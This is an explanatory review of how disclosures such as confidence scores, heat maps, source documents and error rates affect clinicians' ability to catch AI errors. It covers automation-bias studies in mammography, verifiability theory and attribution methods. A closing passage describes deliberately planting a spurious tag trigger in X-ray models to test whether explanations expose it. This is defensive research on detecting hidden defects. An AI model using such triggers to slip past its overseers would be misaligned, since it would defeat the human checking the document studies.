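# Which disclosures let a human expert independently check an AI recommendation

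## What it means to check a recommendation independently

An AI decision-support system gives a professional a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or an estimate of a defendant's risk of rearrest, and leaves the decision to that person. Legislators often want the professional to be able to check the recommendation. Under US law, the status of some medical software depends on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for what it recommends. Developers therefore provide *disclosures*, meaning any further information supplied alongside the recommendation or about the system that made it. Some disclosures help people catch a system's errors, while others mainly make people more willing to agree with it, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

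In breast screening, a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a mammogram on which a commercial AI system has outlined three regions, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Three years of follow-up confirmed that the woman had no cancer, but a radiologist reading the mammogram has only the image, the outlines and the scores.

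The numbers are a kind of *confidence score*, the probability a system assigns to its own answer. The outlines are similar to *feature attribution* but simpler. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and on an image it usually takes the form of a heat map. A developer could also offer *example-based explanations*, such as earlier mammograms that the system treats as similar, along with their biopsy results. The radiologist could learn from *model documentation* which patients' images were used in training, how the system performed in tests and which weaknesses the developer knows about. A language model could add *written reasoning*, a justification in ordinary language. If a system draws on texts, such as a screening guideline or an earlier scan report, it could link to those *source documents* so that she can read them.

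An *independent check* is a judgement of whether a recommendation is right, based on grounds other than the fact that the system made it. The idea is entering professional ethics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, endorses a recommendation that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice on such grounds, and should record their reasons. For the radiologist, the grounds might be the texture of the tissue inside the outline, or the same spot on an older mammogram. If she recalls the woman only because the software marked something, she has not made an independent check, even if the recall turns out to be correct.

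### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the expert follows it or rejects it.

| | Expert follows | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

Labels such as overreliance describe how a case turned out, and they can be unfair to the expert. If the AI is right nine times in ten on some type of case and she is right six times in ten, it is sensible for her to follow it, yet one case in ten will be labelled overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that the usual definitions don't separate a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right from a poor choice on the case at hand.

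Over many cases, an expert's deference and discrimination both matter. *Deference* is the tendency to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, and *discrimination* is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Either can increase without the other. *Trust* is separate from both. It is an attitude that people report on a questionnaire, while *reliance* is what they do. A doctor may say she distrusts a system and still follow its advice at the end of a long shift.

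### Two disclosures with the same score

Suppose an expert decides 100 yes/no cases and the AI is right in 80 of them. With no disclosure, she follows 85% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice, so she decides 68 + 8 = 76 cases correctly.

With disclosure A, she follows 95% of the right advice and rejects only 20% of the wrong advice, so she scores 76 + 4 = 80. With disclosure B, she follows 85% of the right advice, the same as with no disclosure, but rejects 60% of the wrong advice, so she scores 68 + 12 = 80. Researchers who recorded only accuracy would rate the two disclosures as equally good. They would also miss that she could have scored 80 by accepting all the advice unread.

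The difference between A and B appears when the AI gets worse, as it might at a new hospital or after a software update. If the AI is right in only 60 cases and her habits stay the same, she gets 67 right with no disclosure and 75 with B, but A now reduces her total to 65.

| | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Total right, AI right in 80 | Total right, AI right in 60 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
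| No disclosure | 85% | 40% | 76 | 67 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Disclosure A | 95% | 20% | 80 | 65 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Disclosure B | 85% | 60% | 80 | 75 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for the study of people who oversee AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to the taking of advice. Imagine that the expert forms an impression of how sound each recommendation looks. Right advice looks sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, like two bell curves side by side, and she follows whatever clears her threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and c is the position of the threshold:

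d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice the expert follows, and F is the share of wrong advice she follows. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(85%) is 1.036. With no disclosure, she follows 85% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, so d′ is 1.036 − 0.253, or 0.78. A d′ of zero would mean that she follows wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting advice.

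Disclosure A hardly changed d′ but lowered c sharply, which means she became more deferential without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Only disclosure B improved her checking. The calculation assumes, for convenience, two bell curves of equal width. Simply subtracting one rate from the other makes A look even worse, because the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 15.

Checking has to be measured by both how often the expert rejects wrong recommendations and how often they accept correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that if a test of people who work with AI counts only the errors they catch, someone who rejects everything would get full marks. The same paper treats overreliance as a threshold for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

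An expert who never looks at the advice, and who is right 85% of the time on her own, will agree with 85% of right advice and depart from 85% of wrong advice. Her d′ is high, but it reflects only her skill at the task, not any help from the disclosure. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only over cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same logic, measuring how often people switch from a wrong first answer to right advice and how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice. Leaving out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start tends to lower the rate of following right advice and raise the rate of rejecting wrong advice, so these figures aren't directly comparable with figures over all cases.

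### How often experts follow wrong advice

The danger is commonly called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Sánchez traces the idea to research on aviation and later work on clinical software. The bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In one experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

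In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. The researchers planted 12 wrong suggestions among the next 40.

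| Readers | Number | Average time spent reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that five months of experience is as good as ten years. The groups differed on the cases with planted errors, where even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time. The readers did have disclosures to work with. The pictures that accompany *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show an interface with a heat map that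 readers could turn on and off.

The experiment has serious limits. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez therefore takes it as proof that radiologists are susceptible, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers also acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI, so it is unknown how many of the 12 cases the AI got wrong the readers would have misjudged anyway. And because BI-RADS has several categories, readers could choose a wrong rating other than the one the AI suggested. The 19.8% correct rate therefore does not mean that readers followed the AI in the other 80.2% of readings.

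Later experiments fill some of these gaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and gave them to six breast radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%. When they saw it after reaching their own conclusion, they followed it in 34%. They accepted about a third of the errors, fewer than the Dratsch results might suggest, and committing to an answer beforehand made little difference.

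It is unclear how much experience protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience prevents this error entirely.

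The kind of error the AI makes may matter as much as who reads the scan. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system with ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the system's 14 false alarms, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

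The mammogram with three outlines comes from this study. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall without the AI, and two did so with it. The eye-tracking suggests that better checking doesn't explain this improvement. Readers looked more briefly at the false-alarm cases when they had the AI, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers describing a "quicker, more superficial review". Perhaps scores of 10% and 35% reassured the readers.

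### Why higher accuracy or trust is not enough

When an AI is better than a person at a task, as is increasingly the case, the person can become more accurate just by deferring to it. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) summarises an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. Jessie Gommers, one of the researchers, thought that low AI scores had reassured the radiologists and high ones had prompted a second look. Such a gain is good for patients, but it could occur whether the radiologists examined the marked regions and judged for themselves or simply relied on an accurate score.

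Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The larger problem in these data was underreliance, whereas the mammography experiments would suggest overreliance.

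The researchers compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately, nobody sees the AI's answer, and a second person breaks the tie. Accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, giving a discrimination (d′) of about 0.48 and a bias (c) of about −0.31. Although these are rough calculations from pooled averages, discrimination barely changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from siding with the AI more often.

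Guo and colleagues measure the two effects separately, as losses in score. They first calculate R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the human's answer and the AI's and always chooses the one with the higher expected score. They then calculate Rᵐ, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did but picks the best cases for it. If B is the participants' actual score, R − Rᵐ is the loss from following too much or too little, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following on the wrong cases. Both are divided by the most that combining human and AI could have gained. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from a law-school admission test, participants followed the AI more than was ideal, as the original study had suggested, but this lowered their score very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's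 advice on the wrong questions, and telling people to trust the system less would not have recovered it.

Stated trust is weaker evidence than accuracy because it can rise equally for right and wrong advice. In the Dratsch experiment, the planted errors misled the least experienced radiologists most. Diagnostic Imaging reports that this group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Researchers nevertheless measure trust far more often than they measure agreement with wrong advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI. Twenty recorded attitudes such as trust, 33 recorded performance, and two measured how far clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

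## Theory: when a disclosure can help someone catch an error

Few studies record what people do with wrong advice, so it helps to work out first which disclosures could improve checking at all. The three relevant arguments concern what information a disclosure contains, whether it lets someone verify the answer, and whether verifying is worth the effort.

### What an explanation adds to the case itself

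*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as a signal whose value is the amount it adds to the expected quality of a decision. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. She sees the case x (such as a scan and the patient's record) and the system's prediction ŷ, and she may also see an explanation z, such as a heat map. She does not know whether the patient has the disease (the truth s).

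The argument has three premises:

1. Software computes the explanation from the case and the prediction alone, so z = E(ŷ, x).
2. The reader sees the whole case and the prediction.
3. She is an ideal reader. She knows how often every combination of findings and predictions goes with the disease, and she always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Such a reader gains nothing from seeing z, because it depends only on things she already has:

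p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

Here R is the score an ideal reader can expect from the information in the brackets. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more informative about the truth. If x includes everything the model used, the prediction is redundant too, so R(x, ŷ) = R(x).

An ideal reader has no use for the AI, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge that no real reader is ideal. They argue that anyone who offers an explanation assumes the reader falls short of the ideal in a way the explanation can repair. She may have overlooked part of the scan, and a heat map can direct her eyes to it. Or she may struggle to combine her own view with the AI's, in which case she can compare the features the map emphasises with those she would expect to matter. But a reader who knows neither how findings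 relate to the disease nor how often the model errs has no grounds for judging the prediction or the explanation. She needs direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Suppose a system flags 100 chest X-rays for disease and is right about 80 of them. The heat map is centred on the lung in 80 of the 100 cases, and the system is right in 76 of those. In the other 20 it is centred on a printed label in the corner, and the system is right in 4. A radiologist who knows that labels are no sign of disease can reject those 20, which means she follows 95% of the right advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice. Someone without that knowledge can see that the heat maps differ but can't tell from them which advice to reject.

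Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion using causal diagrams. They distinguish understanding the task, understanding the model, and understanding where the model goes wrong. They argue that if a person brings no knowledge of the task, an explanation can improve only her understanding of the model. She might learn to predict all its outputs and still not know when it is wrong. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when the researchers prevented them from using their task knowledge, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The second result is only partly reassuring, because intuitions can be wrong and a wrong recommendation can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

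Source documents, past cases with known outcomes and measured error rates, by contrast, can bring in evidence from outside the model and the case. A document may add a fact about this patient that was missing from x, such as a biopsy result from another hospital. Past outcomes and error rates add no such fact, but they help a real reader learn what premise 3 assumes the ideal reader already knows. This is why Guo, Ustun and Hullman can class similar cases as explanations with no value to an ideal reader, even though a doctor may learn a great deal from them. For example, a doctor who didn't know that a system misses cancers in dense tissue could learn this from a table of its error rates by tissue density.

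The argument is hard to apply to written reasoning. A language model's explanation may include a drug interaction that the doctor had forgotten. The doctor learns something from this, although the ideal reader, who already knows all of pharmacology, would not. Until the doctor looks up the interaction, however, her only evidence for it is the model's explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework helps explain some puzzling results from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Compared with showing the model's prediction alone, highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing two similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so they probably didn't help people check the prediction. They may instead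 have raised accuracy by making people defer to the model more.

In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than two points. The explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already reflected. This failure could have been predicted from a small pilot without explanations.

It might therefore be better to build explanations around what the reader is missing. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests directing people's attention to signals that the AI already uses but they overlook. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP, a standard feature-attribution method, to show which features contribute information that people's decisions don't use. In a crowdsourced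 experiment, people who saw both the adapted and ordinary SHAP scores reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary scores.

### Answers that a person can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only by helping a person check whether the AI's answer is correct, so that she can accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom settles whether the answer is right. Most explanations will therefore not produce *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

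Their clearest example is a maze. The AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze takes a long search, but following a drawn one is quick, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

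The check can confirm that a maze has a solution but can't rule one out, because a good path may exist even if the AI's path crosses a wall. The check can also fail if the question changes slightly. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits and draws only the path to its choice, the person can't tell from the drawing whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would restore the benefit, though the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

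Mathematics offers stronger examples. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps: rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two inputs share an output. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

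(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The third coordinate of the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the second point, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required, and the other sums are only a little longer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) calls this "an extremely quick verification", although he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

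A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the checker Isabelle to confirm the determinant and the shared output, and to extend the result to every higher dimension. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, so the team also proved that the derivatives in their formal version are the ordinary ones. AI helped write the proof, but this doesn't weaken it, because the checker applies the same test whoever wrote the steps.

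No one needs to know how Fable arrived at the map, either. Fok and Weld argue more generally that, in a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether a person can use it to verify the answer.

A cancer prognosis is much harder to check. Suppose a system gives a patient a 60% chance of surviving five years and lists her tumour's stage and her age as the main reasons. Her oncologist can confirm both facts without learning whether the figure should have been 45%. The outcome may take five years to learn, which is too late to help, and even a death would not prove the estimate wrong. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where chance limits what anyone can verify. The oncologist can instead check the system's record, by asking whether about 60 in every 100 past patients with that estimate survived five years. Many diagnoses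 fall between the maze and the prognosis, because a true answer exists but may take a biopsy to establish.

Highlighting the text behind an answer can be conclusive for one question and useless for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles where Einstein was born. Highlighted phrases don't settle whether a film review is positive, because they may all be enthusiastic while the last line calls the film terrible. Fok and Weld describe such errors as plausible but wrong. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, which may lead the reader to reject a correct answer.

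To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. All five tasks where it did showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were public. It shows that the theory fits existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

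Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the theory as too strict. They argue that evidence can be useful without verifying anything if it helps people judge when to rely on their own knowledge. The radiologist who rejects every recommendation centred on a label catches 16 of the system's 20 errors without verifying any diagnosis. Fok and Weld, who say that verification comes in degrees, could answer that she has performed a weak form of it. But the theory is most informative when verification means settling the particular case. If anything that shifts the odds counts as verification, the theory comes close to the truism that explanations help when they are informative.

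A person who catches an AI's error also has to find a better answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them accept all its right answers and reject all its wrong ones. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery gets 82% correct and Blake 55%, because they still have to sort the other 90% of the images themselves.

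### Whether checking is worth the effort

People often skip checks they could perform. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice, whereas other researchers had blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. A person can engage with the task, by solving it herself or checking the AI's answer, or simply accept that answer. She chooses by weighing burdens such as time and mental effort against benefits such as pay or professional pride, though not necessarily consciously. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging easier or more rewarding.

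Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words. A rough version in symbols is that a person checks when

q × B > C

where q is the chance that she thinks the AI is wrong, B is what a right answer is worth to her and C is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the error and leads her to the right answer.) If the AI errs one time in five and a right answer pays 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer pays one cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

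The model could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. People could do the easy tasks themselves, and on hard tasks the explanation was often as hard to follow as the task was to do. The model also implies that as the AI improves and q shrinks, people will skip even checks that take fairly little effort unless the stakes are high.

To test the model, the researchers gave online workers mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested an exit. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall. The mazes were 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard).

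| Study | Participants | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the path highlighted or only the suggested exit | Highlighting reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, of whom 170 were new | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | Less overreliance with highlighting, in medium and hard mazes |
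| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the error was, in hard mazes | No overreliance at all when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get the AI's explanation | They gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to read |

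The studies had 731 participants, counting each person once. Most of the results match the model, including the finding that written directions did no better than no explanation. One prediction failed, because there was no clear sign that highlighting also helped in the medium mazes. The researchers suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the model has no predefined threshold for difficulty. The finding of no overreliance in Study 3 is based on only 15 people.

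The studies mainly measured overreliance, so they do not show how often people followed correct advice. In Study 1, though, highlighting also raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes. If it had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy would probably have fallen, because the AI was right 80% of the time.

A larger problem is that mazes may not closely resemble professional work. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and every maze had one certain solution. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not provide such perfect explanations, and that ordinary heat maps explain only part of a model's behaviour. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that developers have few methods that make checking much less work than the task itself, and suggests that they may need to build some.

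### Hard because it is long, or hard because it is unclear

A later experiment appears to contradict the maze studies. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw the words that had counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

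d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. d is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if 60% agree.

People accepted more wrong suggestions as the decisions became harder. The highlighted words helped them accept fewer on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose and vanished for the hardest biographies. This is the opposite of the maze result, where explanations helped with hard mazes but not easy ones.

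The likely reason is that mazes and biographies are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort, but a patient person will find the one right answer. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the reader may still be unsure whether it describes a professor or a physician. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answer doesn't resolve that doubt, because the reader has no firm answer of their own to compare with it. Zhang and colleagues think medical images are more like the biographies, because an unclear scan is no more complex than a clear one but the diagnosis is less certain. If so, heat maps will help doctors least when the diagnosis is uncertain, which is when they most want a second opinion.

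The evidence is only suggestive. The highlights' effect on agreement with wrong advice varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). The researchers had expected no benefit on easy decisions, so the main positive finding was a surprise. They analysed only the cases in which the AI was wrong, so it is unclear whether the highlights also made people reject more correct advice on easy biographies.

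### Predictions

The three arguments lead to predictions that experiments can test:

- Heat maps and feature weights should improve discrimination (d′) only among people who already know something about the task or the model's typical mistakes. For everyone else they should change only deference (c). If complete novices caught more errors with a heat map and nothing else, the information argument would be in trouble.
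- People who don't know where a system tends to fail should reject more of its wrong advice after seeing its error rates or the outcomes of past cases. Another account of how it reached the same recommendation should help them less.
- Highlighted text should help when a passage settles the question, and fail when the question calls for judgement. Making an explanation more faithful should not, by itself, help anyone catch an error in a single case.
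- A disclosure should reduce overreliance most where the task is laborious, the check is short and a mistake is costly to the person deciding. Time pressure should weaken the effect.

The arguments disagree about two kinds of disclosure, error rates and long source documents. Error rates cannot verify any single answer, so on a strict reading of Fok and Weld they should help little, but the information argument gives them real value. A forty-page source document may completely settle whether a recommendation is correct, so it should be useful on Fok and Weld's account, but the cost-benefit model predicts that a busy doctor will not open it.

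## Tests of the disclosures on the model alone

Researchers can test much of a disclosure's accuracy without showing it to anyone. A feature attribution should be *faithful*, meaning it reflects what produced the output. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Written reasoning should include whatever changed the answer, and a cited source should support the sentence that cites it. A disclosure that fails these tests gives an expert poor grounds for an independent check, however convincing it looks.

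### How software computes feature attributions

The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a system estimates a patient's risk of serious infection, in per cent. It gives 10 with neither fever nor a raised white-cell count, 30 with fever alone, 20 with the raised count alone and 70 with both. For a patient who has both, the calculation goes like this:

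1. Add fever first, and the risk rises from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20. Adding the white-cell count then takes it from 30 to 70, a contribution of 40.
2. Reverse the order, and the white-cell count contributes 10 (from 10 to 20) and fever contributes 50 (from 20 to 70).
3. Average the two orders. Fever gets (20 + 50) / 2 = 35, and the white-cell count gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25.

The attributions add up to 60, the gap between 70 and 10. With more inputs, the software averages over every possible order of the inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the average.

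This calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill. If she has a harmless virus and her true risk is 15%, the attributions are still 35 and 25, because they only divide up the model's estimate.

Attributions also depend on a choice the reader may never see. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from reference patients. In the example, the reference patient had neither sign. If the reference patient instead has a raised white-cell count but no fever, the starting risk is 20, adding the patient's own count changes nothing, and adding fever raises the risk to 70. Fever now gets 50 and the white-cell count gets 0, for the same patient and the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to these assumptions, and they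 want researchers to report the assumptions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which replaces the model with a simple formula that holds only near the case in question. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In the infection example, if each sign removed halves a copy's weight, LIME gives fever 40 and the white-cell count 30. A different weighting would give different numbers. In larger problems the software draws the copies at random, so two runs can give different attributions, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

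Grad-CAM produces heat maps for image networks. Such a network converts an image into a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM then works in three steps:

1. For each grid Fᵏ, calculate how much the score y for the diagnosis would change if each cell's value rose slightly. The average over all cells is the grid's weight, αₖ.
2. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
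3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the result over the image.

αₖ = average over cells of ∂y/∂Fᵏ

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖFᵏ)

With two grids weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and lights up, while a cell with values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and stays blank. The smooth contours come from stretching the grid. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a brain-scan network whose final grid has only 12 × 12 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels.

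### Maps that barely depend on the model

In an early test of heat maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM maps changed, as did maps of the plain gradient (how much each pixel affects the output). Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals, hardly changed. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not use to classify new images. Guided Backprop maps of these networks still highlighted the handwritten digits. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

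Some failures were harder to see. After the researchers randomised several of the model's layers, a method called Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. A viewer could easily have taken the picture for a sensible explanation.

The results depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed the sanity checks. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it marks the parts of the image that drove the prediction.

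### Looking for a planted defect

A more demanding test is to build a defective model on purpose and see whether the explanation exposes the defect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age from a set of hand X-rays that included these images. They called a network defective if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They ran similar tests with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with stripes or a blurred background in place of the tag.

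On tagged images, the maps highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it for sound models that did not use it. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that marked only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog photos, model uses tag | Dog photos, model ignores tag |
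|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the defective model's maps were closer to the ideal, but not by much. On the dog photographs, the two models' scores differed even less, and the gradient maps marked the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. Guided Backprop scored highest throughout, probably because it picks out sharp edges and so marks a tag whether or not the model uses it.

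None of the methods reliably exposed reliance on the blurred background. A map can highlight the tag only if the image contains it, so the tester must already suspect the tag and choose a tagged image. The researchers also gave explanations to people, and participants who had not heard about the cue did not conclusively reject the defective models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, found that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

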